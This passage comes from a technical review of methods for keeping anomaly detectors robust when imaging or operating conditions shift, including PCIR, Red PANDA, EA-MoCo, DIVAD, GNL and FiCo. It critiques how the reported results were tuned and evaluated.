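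Fashion-MNIST is the exception, since three of the five detectors lost between 1 and 2 points on unchanged images. These images all share one setting of each style factor, so there may have been little stylistic noise for the penalty to remove, in which case it could only remove useful information. A factory with one camera and no plans to change it might see a similar small loss.

### Which data determined the penalty weight?

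Carvalho and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, which they take as a sign that a simple search is enough to find a good value.

The best weight for the regulariser could vary a lot between datasets. For STFPM it was 100 on Camelyon17, 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, while for CSI it was 1 on all three. A new user would therefore have to choose the weight for their own data. On Camelyon17, STFPM and CFA both did best with a weight of 100, the largest tried, so a larger one might have worked better. The list of chosen settings does not include Waterbirds.

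Carvalho and colleagues report that even a weight of 0.001 in the sweep was better than no penalty, which is hard to explain by the penalty alone. With two environments and a single Gaussian kernel, the MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$. Their formula counts each pair twice, so at this weight the penalty would add less than 0.003 to the training loss. That could matter if the detector's own loss is tiny, but the improvement could also come from balanced batches or chance.

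For DiagViB-6, the researchers created validation environments with the same style settings as the training environments. However, they do not say which data they used to choose the best weight. They plotted the sweep on the test environments, including the shifted ones, and may have chosen the weight from those curves. The Fashion-MNIST results are weak evidence for this. STFPM's chosen weight lowered its AUROC on unchanged images from 0.752 to 0.733, so a search based on unchanged images would probably have preferred a weaker penalty.

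If they did use the test environments, the comparison favours PCIR in two ways. One is luck, because the best of six attempts with the penalised detector is compared with a single attempt with the unmodified one. Suppose the penalty had no effect and AUROC in one hospital varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.012, which is typical of the Camelyon17 tables. An average over five runs would then have a standard error of about 0.005, and the best of six such averages would on average exceed the unmodified detector's by about 0.007. This is more than the average gains of CFA and reverse distillation with three training hospitals, but luck of this kind cannot explain Red PANDA's much larger gain of 6 to 8 points.

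The other advantage is that the chosen weight suits the particular hospitals in the test. A laboratory that sends a detector to a new hospital cannot search for the best weight there without labelled tumours from that hospital, which it could also use to adjust the detector in other ways.

Results from familiar conditions can be a poor substitute. Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds with a method that minimises the error on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. They compared three ways of limiting how closely the classifier fits its training data:

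| Setting | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on the network's weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopping training early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Choosing the setting by average accuracy would have picked the one that did worst on the hardest combination. Similarly, tuning a detector only on familiar images could leave the penalty too weak.

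The validation set that comes with Waterbirds avoids this problem, but it has unusually many examples from the rare environment. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately split each kind of bird equally between land and water in this set, and warn that a skewed validation set would make tuning noisier. According to *ExMap*, it contains 466 land birds on water, more than twice as many normal examples on water as the training set, and 133 water birds on water, which serve as labelled anomalies. If Carvalho and colleagues tuned on this set, they had far more information about the rare environment than the training data provided. Setting aside a fifth of their training images would have given them a validation set with about 37 land birds on water and no anomalies.

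A more realistic approach would be to hold out one of the training hospitals, choose the weight that works best there, and then test on the remaining hospitals. This would still require some labelled tumours from the held-out hospital, because you cannot compute AUROC from healthy slides alone.

*Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) studies a related penalty for predictors, which discourages reliance on features whose averages differ between environments. It lists the version tuned directly on the test environment separately, as "Oracle", so readers can see how much of a method's performance depends on information that would not be available in practice. The PCIR results do not allow this comparison.

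### Replications and later use

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or used PCIR as a baseline in a later paper. The evidence for its effectiveness therefore comes from one 2023 study. A replication would be practical, since the code is public and the original project used 3,400 hours of GPU time in total, including development.

The encoders in the study are also old. All six detectors used versions of ResNet, an image network introduced in 2015, with 18 to 50 layers. Newer encoders such as DINOv3 lose less performance under some of the shifts in RobustAD, so PCIR might have less to correct in them. But PCIR greatly improved Red PANDA and Mean-Shifted in unseen hospitals even though both started from pretrained networks, so pretraining alone did not make the penalty redundant.

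## What other methods use environment labels, and do they work?

Red PANDA, one of the six detectors in the PCIR experiments, uses environment labels even without the penalty. Other methods use the labels to pretrain an encoder or to make a generative model store information about the environment separately. All of them train the detector on normal data, and none needs an environment label for a new input.

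### Red PANDA

Nobody can list every possible anomaly in advance, but an operator can often name something to ignore, such as the camera angle. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, call this a nuisance attribute and attach its value $n_i$ to every normal training image $x_i$. They start with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and train it further with the contrastive loss

$$L_{\text{con}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j,\; n_i = n_j} e^{\text{sim}(f(x_i), f(x_j))},$$

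where sim is a scaled cosine similarity. Lowering this loss pushes images apart, but only if they share a nuisance value. If the attribute is "photo or sketch", photos of shoes move away from other photos and sketches from other sketches.

Suppose two encoders each map four images, a photo and a sketch of a boot and a photo and a sketch of a trainer, to points on a circle. The first puts both boots at 0° and both trainers at 180°. The second puts the photos at 0° and 180° and the sketches at 90° and 270°. An ordinary contrastive loss, summed over all six pairs, is 1.93 for the first encoder and 1.56 for the second, so it rewards separating photos from sketches. The loss above is $-0.31$ for both, so it neither rewards nor penalises encoding the nuisance attribute.

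With many images, the loss tends to spread each group evenly over a sphere, so photos and sketches end up with the same distribution. PCIR has the same aim, and under both methods a photo and a sketch of the same shoe may still have different representations. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but say that the representations often match in practice. They also argue that even when representations are spread evenly, a high-dimensional space still has the sparse regions that anomaly detection needs to distinguish anomalies.

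Two further losses help to preserve information:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = -\text{sim}\big(f(A_1(x_i)), f(A_2(x_i))\big), \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_i \ell\big(x_i, G(f(x_i), n_i)\big).$$

The first pulls together two altered copies of an image, $A_1(x_i)$ and $A_2(x_i)$. The second trains a generator $G$ to rebuild the image. Here $\ell$ measures the error in the features of another pretrained network. The generator receives $n_i$ separately, so the encoder does not have to store it. The anomaly score is the cosine distance to the nearest normal training image.

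For their tests, Cohen and colleagues removed some combinations of object and nuisance value from the training data. In Edges2Shoes, for example, slippers are the anomalies, and the training set has no photos of sandals or sketches of boots. These missing combinations are called "pseudo-anomalies" because they are normal inputs that look unfamiliar. The table gives three AUROC values for each method. The ideal value for pseudo-anomalies against familiar normal images is 0.5.

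| Dataset (nuisance attribute) | Method | Anomalies against all normal images | Pseudo-anomalies against familiar images | Anomalies against pseudo-anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D (camera angle) | Mean-Shifted | 0.943 | 0.595 | 0.917 |
| | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB, toy figures (camera direction) | Mean-Shifted | 0.948 | 0.870 | 0.811 |
| | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
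| Edges2Shoes (photo or sketch) | Mean-Shifted | 0.486 | 0.790 | 0.386 |
| | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, the overall AUROCs of Red PANDA and Mean-Shifted differ by 0.005, less than Red PANDA's standard deviation of 0.008 between runs. But a true anomaly outscored a pseudo-anomaly 94% of the time with Red PANDA and 81% of the time with Mean-Shifted. An alarm with a single threshold depends on this comparison, which the PCIR experiments did not measure. These tests are easier than detecting anomalies at a new hospital, because every nuisance value appears somewhere in the training data.

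Replacing Red PANDA's separate contrastive losses with one loss for all images lowered overall AUROC by 15 to 21 points, which suggests that the labels matter. But the single-loss version is a weak baseline. On Cars3D and SmallNORB, it did worse than a nearest-neighbour detector using the original ImageNet features, and Red PANDA beat that detector by only 4 to 5 points.

On Edges2Shoes, which was harder, Red PANDA still gave unfamiliar combinations higher scores than familiar ones, and did so more often than the detector with the original features (0.711 against 0.631). The reported AUROC of 0.719 means that true anomalies usually scored higher than pseudo-anomalies, although Cohen and colleagues write the opposite.

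According to the Red PANDA paper, the method will probably do less well on data collected in the wild and when the normal objects differ greatly between nuisance values. The results on hospital slides are consistent with the first concern, since Red PANDA without PCIR did much worse in unseen hospitals than in the training ones.

### Pretraining the encoder

Invariant risk minimisation does not help a detector when every training label is "normal". In *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) get around this by dividing the normal data into two classes and pretraining an encoder to tell them apart. They used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures of animals, and treated each camera as an environment. They divided the species into two normal classes and one anomalous class, and trained a ResNet-18 as the encoder on the normal classes. Eight standard detectors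 then used its representations to look for anomalies in pictures from cameras not in the training data.

Ordinary training minimises the average classification error. Smeu and colleagues compared it with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and two other methods that use the environment labels:

- Fish minimises $\sum_e R^e - \gamma \sum_{e \neq e'} g_e \cdot g_{e'}$, where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$, $g_e$ is its gradient and $\gamma$ is a weight. A background that helps at one camera and misleads at another produces gradients in opposite directions, which raises the loss.
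- LISA applies the classification loss to blends of two images, $c\,x_i + (1-c)\,x_j$, with labels blended in the same proportions. The two images either share a label but not an environment, or share an environment but not a label, so the background becomes a poorer guide to the label.

They also proposed EA-MoCo, which needs environment labels but no classes. It adapts MoCo v3, a contrastive method with a loss of the form

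$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i, z_+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z_i, z_+)/\tau} + \sum_{-} e^{\text{sim}(z_i, z_-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_i$ represents an image, $z_+$ its partner, and each $z_-$ another image in the batch, while $\tau$ is a scaling constant. In MoCo v3, the partner is an altered copy of the same image. In EA-MoCo, it is the most similar image from another, randomly chosen camera, so the encoder learns to represent similar animals alike despite different backgrounds. EA-MoCo measures similarity by comparing the images' codes from an autoencoder trained on all the cameras. These codes also describe the background, so a deer in snow might be paired with a fox in snow.

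The table shows AUROC in per cent. PCA, one of the eight detectors, learns the main directions in which normal data vary. It has a large effect on the averages, so the fourth column leaves it out.

| Pretraining | Environment labels | Mean of eight detectors | Mean without PCA | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | No | 60.2 | 59.6 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet | No | 61.2 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
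| Ordinary training | No | 63.0 | 66.3 | 75.7 |
| Fish | Yes | 65.1 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.8 | 67.1 | 77.7 |
| LISA | Yes | 71.1 | 73.3 | 66.9 |
| MoCo v3 | No | 70.4 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| EA-MoCo | Yes | 71.7 | 72.3 | 77.0 |

Environment labels added only 1.3 points to EA-MoCo's performance compared with MoCo v3, which doesn't use them. Smeu and colleagues emphasise EA-MoCo's 8.7-point gain over ordinary training, but MoCo v3 had already gained 7.4 of those points. The labels helped six of the eight detectors, while one, local outlier factor, lost 7.4 points.

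The gains from Fish and IRM depend heavily on PCA, which scored only 40.4 after ordinary training. Without PCA, Fish did slightly worse than ordinary training, and IRM's advantage shrank from almost 4 points to less than 1. LISA kept a 7-point advantage, which is the best evidence here for using the labels. But LISA blends pairs of images, which could help even if the pairs were random, and the experiment did not test that.

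The highest score for any combination of encoder and detector was 78.9, from nearest neighbours with plain MoCo v3. Nearest neighbours also reached 73.2 with a randomly initialised, untrained encoder, so pictures of the anomalous species may differ from those of the normal species in something simple, such as brightness. Smeu and colleagues chose the detectors' settings to suit ordinary training, which should have favoured the baseline. They give no error bars, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

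The same group later tried a simpler approach that leaves the encoder unchanged. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, score each feature $i$ by how much its distribution $P_i$ differs between environments,

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \neq b}\big[W(P_i^a, P_i^b)\big],$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $a$ and $b$ are training environments. They then drop the features with the highest scores. For a single feature, the Wasserstein distance takes little more than sorting the values, so cost is not a problem.

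The results were mixed. Among five detectors trained on satellite photographs from four parts of the world and tested on photographs from Australia, the largest gain in AUROC was 8 points, from 41.9 to 49.9, which is about chance. On DomainNet, where the test images were two unfamiliar kinds of drawing, no detector gained more than 1 point. The method did better on artificial images with a strong correlation between object and background, where a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC rose from 79.8 to 85.1. These are the best results over different numbers of dropped features, so someone who had to choose the number in advance might gain less.

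### Why did pretraining fail on digits and clothes?

Carvalho and colleagues tested IRM and LISA pretraining on their altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They report that performance dropped sharply compared with the plain detectors, for every method and on both datasets, and was less robust than with PCIR. They give these results only as bar charts without numbers, and they do not say which classes the encoder learned to distinguish.

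The two papers could both be right because they use different baselines. Smeu and colleagues compare environment-aware pretraining with ordinary training on the same two classes. Carvalho and colleagues compare it with complete detectors, most of which start from a pretrained encoder. Pretraining with environment labels may be better than ordinary training on a narrow task but worse than starting from a good general encoder. On iWildCam, the ImageNet encoder did little better than random weights, so replacing it lost little performance.

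The choice of classes may matter even more, because a classifier needs to keep only the features that separate its classes. Telling two large groups of species apart probably requires some features that describe animals. In the MNIST experiment, only one digit is normal, so there is no obvious second class. If the task were to tell 0 from 1, an encoder could detect only whether there is a closed loop, and a detector using that encoder might mistake a 6 for a 0.

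MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also had only two training environments, which may be too few to expose a shortcut. After pretraining, Mean-Shifted, CSI and Red PANDA train the encoder further with nothing to preserve the invariance. This further training cannot explain the drop for STFPM or reverse distillation, whose teachers stay fixed.

The most useful missing comparison is with ordinary pretraining on the same classes. If that had failed equally badly, the task would explain the poor results, not IRM or LISA. Carvalho and colleagues also object that labels for a second task are rarely available in anomaly detection. This is a fair criticism of IRM, Fish and LISA, but not of EA-MoCo, which they did not test.

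### DIVAD

Server monitoring can involve many environments, such as different machines or settings. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (Jacob and Diao, 2025) uses 22 training environments in Exathlon, each a combination of settings and input rate for the data-processing jobs. PCIR would have to compare 231 pairs of environments, with about six examples per environment in a batch of 128. Jacob and Diao avoid such comparisons because they take a lot of computation, and avoid adversarial training because it can be unstable.

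Their method, DIVAD, is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes and learns to rebuild the input from them. DIVAD has two encoders. One produces $z_d$, which should describe the environment $d$, and the other produces $z_y$, which should describe everything that does not depend on it. Training maximises

$$\begin{aligned} &\mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z_d, z_y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z_y \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_y)\big) \\ &\quad - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(z_d \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_d \mid d)\big) + \alpha_d\, \mathbb{E}[\log q(d \mid z_d)]. \end{aligned}$$

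The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from both codes. The two KL terms keep each code close to its prior, a reference distribution. The last term rewards a classifier for identifying the environment from $z_d$. The weights $\beta$ and $\alpha_d$ set how much these terms count.

The prior for $z_d$ can differ between environments, but the prior for $z_y$ is the same for all of them. Suppose memory use is high in one environment and low in another, and a code represents this with a mean of 3 or $-3$ and a variance of 1. If the prior for $z_y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, storing this information in $z_y$ adds $3^2/2 = 4.5$ per example, multiplied by $\beta$, to the loss. Storing it in $z_d$ adds nothing once the prior means have moved to 3 and $-3$. Training therefore favours storing the environment in $z_d$, but no term in the loss prevents $z_y$ from containing it too.

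DIVAD scores a new input by computing only $z_y$ and taking its negative log-probability under a distribution that describes normal codes. The simplest choice is the prior, which in one version, DIVAD-G, is a single standard Gaussian. If the normal codes cluster at $-1$ and 1, an anomaly at 0 scores 0.92 and a normal input scores 1.42, because the prior is densest at 0, where there are no normal codes. Jacob and Diao's second version, DIVAD-GM, learns a mixture of Gaussians, which can follow such clusters. They also tried fitting a new distribution to the training codes after training, which helped DIVAD-G considerably and made less difference to DIVAD-GM.

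A mixture could assign one Gaussian to each environment, which would let $z_y$ retain information about the environment with little penalty. Jacob and Diao's plots suggest that this mostly did not happen, since the test environments form distinct clusters in $z_d$ but are much more mixed in $z_y$.

The DIVAD paper compares DIVAD with 13 existing detectors on Exathlon by peak F1, the F1 score at whichever threshold works best on the test set. The figures are for each method's best run.

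| Method | Peak F1 |
|---|---|
| DIVAD-GM | 0.79 |
| DIVAD-G | 0.76 |
| TranAD, the best existing detector | 0.66 |
| OmniAnomaly, the best existing detector that models the data's distribution | 0.58 |

These are gains of 20% and 15% over TranAD. A plain variational autoencoder is in the same group as OmniAnomaly, so it scored no more than 0.58. One threshold had to work for all the test runs, which is stricter than requiring a high AUROC within each environment. But Jacob and Diao chose the threshold and the best run using test labels, which an operator would not have.

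The two DIVAD versions in the table use measurements from one moment at a time. Versions that use windows of 20 measurements did not beat TranAD, probably because most Exathlon anomalies are unusual only in their context. For example, a burst of input makes processing slower than usual for that run, but the same delay would be normal in a run with other settings. Once DIVAD has removed the effect of the settings, a combination of measurements at a single moment can reveal such an anomaly.

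DIVAD-GM beat TranAD's score of 0.66 at every value of $\beta$ tested, although its score was up to 16% higher at the best value than at the worst. It could also reach its best performance with $\alpha_d = 0$, which removes the environment classifier, but typical runs were much better with a suitable positive weight. Even with $\alpha_d = 0$, the prior for $z_d$ still uses the environment labels, so the ablations do not show how much of the gain comes from the labels and how much from scoring the codes instead of the reconstruction.

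The Application Server Dataset contains 19 measurements, taken every five minutes, from each of 12 servers. Jacob and Diao trained on 11 servers and tested on the twelfth, repeating this for each server. The best run of DIVAD-GM beat the best run of TranAD on 11 of the 12, and by more than 10% on eight. Its median run was better on only seven, so much of the benefit depends on finding good settings. The version with windows did better than the one without, whereas the opposite was true on Exathlon. An operator without labelled anomalies would have no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

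### What each method needs

| Method | Labels on the normal training data | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PCIR | Environment | Too few examples per environment in a batch |
| Red PANDA | Value of the attribute to ignore | Normal objects must be similar across values |
| IRM, Fish or LISA pretraining | Environment and at least two normal classes | Finding classes that teach the encoder something useful |
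| EA-MoCo | Environment | Finding similar images from different environments |
| DIVAD | Environment | Choosing the version and settings |

Attribute labels and environment labels both assign a category to each example, but they differ in which variation the method learns to ignore. A camera-angle label doesn't cover lighting, so a detector trained with it may still fail when the lighting changes. A hospital label covers every difference between hospitals at once, including the stain, the scanner and differences between patients that the detector may need to keep.

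Environment labels are often easy to get, because a monitoring system records which server produced its data. A general model can sometimes supply attribute labels too. Cohen and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, could distinguish photos from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

Some recent methods also require a few known anomalies. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* alternates between learning a representation from normal data and adjusting a classifier with 5 to 50 examples of each known type of anomaly. On five types of network attack that were absent from training, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96, which was 1 to 12 points above the best competing method. Some of the published F1 scores do not match the precision and recall beside them, so AUROC is the safer measure. These tests mainly cover new types of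 anomaly, not new conditions.

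## Can invariance be learned without environment labels?

PCIR, Red PANDA, EA-MoCo and DIVAD all need a label for every training example, recording its environment or the attribute to ignore. A factory with a single camera has only one environment, so PCIR would have no other environment to compare it with. Hospitals may use several scanners but have no record of which one produced each image. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes the labels are missing, because clinical datasets often lack reliable metadata.

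### Altered copies in place of environments

A common substitute is to create the variation artificially. Researchers alter each normal image in ways they consider harmless, such as changing its colours, and train the encoder to give the original and its copies similar representations. For an image $x$ with altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$, the penalty can be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'_k))\big).$$

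This penalty is stricter than PCIR's because it compares each image with its own copies, whereas PCIR compares whole distributions. The product encoder $Z = X_a X_e$ had a PCIR penalty of zero, but here it would get the largest possible penalty, 2, because it represents a healthy slide and its restained copy as 1 and $-1$.

Matching copies also avoids PCIR's difficulty with hospitals whose patients differ in age. A slide and its restained copy show the same tissue, so matching them does not train the encoder to discard features that change with age.

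In exchange, researchers have to guess the shift in advance. An encoder trained to ignore colour may still react to blur. The alterations also must not make a normal image anomalous. If a factory makes white tablets, a yellow tint could come from a new lamp or from a contaminated batch, and training on tinted copies would teach the detector to ignore both.

Some methods use altered copies of normal data as artificial anomalies rather than to teach invariance. The survey *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that masking, perturbing or rearranging the data can serve either purpose. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on detecting rare malignant cells, tests a method that treats strongly altered images of normal cells as abnormal.

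### How GNL works

GNL (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) adds penalties of this kind to reverse distillation, which trains a student decoder to reconstruct a fixed teacher's features from the compressed output of a bottleneck.

GNL makes two altered copies of each training image with AugMix, which blends the results of several random chains of simple image operations. Cao, Zhu and Pang removed operations that might create anomalies, such as shears and translations. A sheared bottle, for instance, could look like a bent one. The training loss is

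$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{RD}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{abs}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{lowf}},$$

where $L_{\text{RD}}$ is the usual loss of reverse distillation. $L_{\text{abs}}$ compares the original with its copies at the bottleneck, which holds the most abstract description of the image. $L_{\text{lowf}}$ compares them at the last block of the decoder, which reconstructs simple features such as edges and corners. A bottleneck with a constant output would make both comparisons perfect, but $L_{\text{RD}}$ discourages this because the student could then no longer reconstruct the features of different images.

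GNL also corrects each test image. It picks a random normal training image and, in the first two blocks of the teacher, moves the test image's feature values towards those of the training image. To do this, it sorts both sets of values and combines those of equal rank:

$$c_{(i)} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,c_{(i)} + \alpha\,v_{(i)},$$

where $c_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value for the test image and $v_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest for the training image. Suppose the test values are 5, 1 and 9 and the training values are 0, 2 and 4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the test values become 3.5, 0.5 and 6.5. The largest value is still in the same place, so the pattern survives, but the overall level has moved halfway to that of the training image. If the 9 came from a defect, the correction has weakened the evidence for it too.

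### What GNL gained and lost

The table compares plain reverse distillation with GNL by AUROC, in per cent.

| Training images | Test images | Reverse distillation | GNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Unchanged | 98.9 | 96.9 |
| | MNIST-M (coloured patches) | 58.1 | 70.9 |
| PACS photographs | Unchanged | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| | Art paintings | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| | Cartoons | 60.3 | 68.0 |
| | Sketches | 55.1 | 62.4 |
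| MVTec AD | Unchanged | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| | Contrast | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| | Noise | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| | Blur | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unchanged | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| | Noise | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| | Blur | 66.7 | 64.0 |

The largest gain was on MNIST-M, where GNL more than doubled the margin above chance but recovered only 13 of the 41 points that reverse distillation had lost to the coloured patches. On MNIST, Cao, Zhu and Pang set $\alpha$ to 0.9 instead of the 0.5 they used elsewhere, so the test-time correction replaced most of each digit's feature values. They did not separate the effects of training and correction on this dataset.

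GNL did slightly worse than reverse distillation on blurred images and on the unchanged images of three datasets. It did better on PACS photographs, and Cao, Zhu and Pang suggest that this is because the photographs already contain several styles and reverse distillation overfits to one of them. On sketches, GNL scored 62.4, still below the 63.8 of f-AnoGAN, the older method that generates normal images, although f-AnoGAN did much worse on photographs.

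GNL's stability under strong contrast changes may not predict how well it handles unfamiliar shifts. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute this stability to AutoContrast, an AugMix operation that in effect prepared the detector for the test during training. They add that GNL performs worse when its alterations represent the real shift poorly, and that it needs a stored normal image at test time, which privacy rules may forbid.

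An ablation on PACS shows what each part of GNL contributes:

| Version | Photographs | Mean of art, cartoons and sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 81.5 | 58.8 |
| With $L_{\text{abs}}$ only | 82.0 | 60.4 |
| With $L_{\text{lowf}}$ only | 82.9 | 59.7 |
| With both losses | 85.7 | 61.7 |
| With test-time correction only | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Complete GNL | 87.7 | 65.3 |

Under shift, the two training losses together added 2.9 points and the test-time correction added 2.3. The complete method added 6.5 points, more than the two gains combined. Cao, Zhu and Pang put the improvement from training at 4 to 7 points, but their figures for the three shifted sets are 1.3, 5.3 and 2.1.

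That extra gain may be partly luck. *Filter or Compensate* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a rerun of GNL that scored 58.1 on sketches instead of 62.4. The mean under shift was then 63.7, which is 4.9 points above reverse distillation and about what the separate gains would predict. Small changes in the weights of the three losses also moved the sketch score by up to 3 points, so differences of that size on a single kind of picture mean little.

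### FiCo and the problem of a student that ignores style

Chen and colleagues point out a problem with making only the student invariant to style. The teacher is fixed and still encodes style, so if the student learns to discard it, their outputs differ on every image in a new style. The detector treats that difference as a sign of an anomaly.

In the earlier example, each slide is encoded as two numbers for the tissue and two for the stain, and scored by one minus cosine similarity. One student might learn to reconstruct healthy tissue in the old hospital's stain, $(1, 0, 3, 0)$, whatever the slide's stain. A second student might reconstruct healthy tissue in the slide's own stain.

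| Slide from the new hospital | Teacher | Score with the old stain | Score with the slide's own stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $(1,0,0,3)$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tumour | $(0,1,0,3)$ | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The invariant student is no better than the original detector, since both give the healthy slide a score of 0.9. The student that restores the stain gives the same scores as at the old hospital, 0 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for a tumour, so one threshold works for both hospitals. The difference between teacher and student has to be invariant, and a student can achieve that by following the teacher's style. GNL's test-time correction addresses the same mismatch by moving the teacher's features towards the old stain instead.

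Chen and colleagues' method, FiCo ("Filter or Compensate"), adds a compensation module after each block of the student. The detector compares the teacher with $f_k + C_k(f_k)$, where $f_k$ is the output of block $k$ and $C_k$ is its module. Training pushes this sum to match the teacher on both original and altered images, so the modules learn to restore style.

A filter module is then meant to keep style in the compensation modules and out of the student's main blocks, so that the main blocks can specialise in normal content. It converts the last compensation module's output into the format of the earlier blocks, and a loss penalises the squared difference between the result and the earlier modules' outputs. A further loss keeps the last compensation module's outputs similar for an image and its copies. FiCo discards the filter after training but keeps the compensation modules.

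These aims conflict if taken to the limit. A compensation module receives only the student's features, so if the student had removed every trace of the stain, the module would have no information about which stain to restore. In practice the penalties are soft and some style information remains in the features. In the examples that Chen and colleagues show, the student's features differ from the teacher's in both defective and restyled regions before compensation, but mostly at the defects afterward.

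On PACS, FiCo's AUROC averaged 72.6 over photographs and the three shifted sets, compared with 69.7 for the rerun of GNL and 70.9 for GNL's published results. On sketches it scored 62.3, below GNL's published 62.4. RD++, an improved version of reverse distillation that was not designed for shifts, averaged 68.6. Much of the progress on this benchmark therefore did not depend on learning invariance.

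| Version | PACS average |
|---|---|
| GNL, rerun | 69.7 |
| With compensation | 70.1 |
| With compensation and filter | 71.7 |
| Complete FiCo | 72.6 |

Compensation alone, which directly addresses the mismatch, added less than half a point and slightly lowered the score on art. The filter added more, but it works on the outputs of the compensation modules, so the experiment could not test it without them.

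The differences were smaller elsewhere. FiCo averaged 97.6 on MVTec, against 96.4 for the rerun of GNL and 95.7 for both PatchCore and reverse distillation. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 71.1, less than a point above reverse distillation, and did 4 points worse on unchanged images. The extra computing time is modest, with training about a third slower than GNL's and test time rising from 41 to 46 milliseconds per image.

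### Adding artificial anomalies

*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested GNL on 12 pairs of datasets, such as street scenes from real cities and from a computer game. Under shift, GNL averaged an AUROC of 58.2, compared with 57.6 for plain reverse distillation. This advantage came entirely from one pair, altered MNIST digits, where GNL led by 12 points. On the other 11 pairs, reverse distillation was slightly ahead on average.

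Their own method also needs no environment labels, but it adds artificial anomalies. It first estimates which region of a normal image matters most, using a pretrained network's saliency maps for the image and a lightly altered copy. It then distorts a part of that region covering 20% to 50% of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged, so the artificial anomaly has the same background and lighting as the normal image. The student learns to match the teacher on normal images, including lightly altered ones, and to differ from it on the distorted ones.

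This method averaged 76.6 under shift, compared with 63.7 for Red PANDA, which had the environment labels. An ablation removed the artificial anomalies and kept only the light alterations, which Mirzaei and colleagues describe as similar to GNL. AUROC under shift then fell from 87.6 to 54.3 on MVTec, from 74.0 to 56.7 on Waterbirds and from 79.0 to 54.2 on brain scans.

Light alterations show the detector which changes to ignore, and the distorted images also show it which changes to report. Normal data alone do not contain information about what to report, so this addition may explain the large gain. But it comes from the researchers' idea of an anomaly. A local distortion is more like a scratch on a hazelnut than a fraudulent payment, and the researchers' theoretical bound on the detector's error grows with the distance between artificial and real anomalies.

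### Can a computer infer the environments?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm cannot, in general, recover unrecorded environments by sorting the training examples into groups. The paper's example has a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1. The same data could have come from either of two processes, each with two equally common environments. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

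| Process | Environment | $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ | $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $X_1$ is stable | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| B: $X_2$ is stable | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |

Without environment labels, both processes give the same joint distribution. In each, $X_1$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases, $X_2$ in 85%, and both in 63.75%. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues show that such an alternative explanation exists whenever the data contain unstable features related to the label.

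They confirmed this with coloured digits. EIIL, an existing method that infers environments from an ordinary classifier's predictions, had a test accuracy of 67% when the digit's shape was the stable feature and its colour was misleading. When they reversed the roles, its accuracy was 18%. Invariant risk minimisation with the true environment labels reached 66% in the first case and 85% in the second. EIIL succeeded in the first case because its built-in assumption happened to hold there.

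Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses extra information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place of recording. (This $Z$ is not the representation.) It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts examples into environments, choosing the grouping that makes the current representation look as unstable as possible, while the representation learns to remain stable. Writing $H$ for the uncertainty about the label, they require two conditions:

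$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

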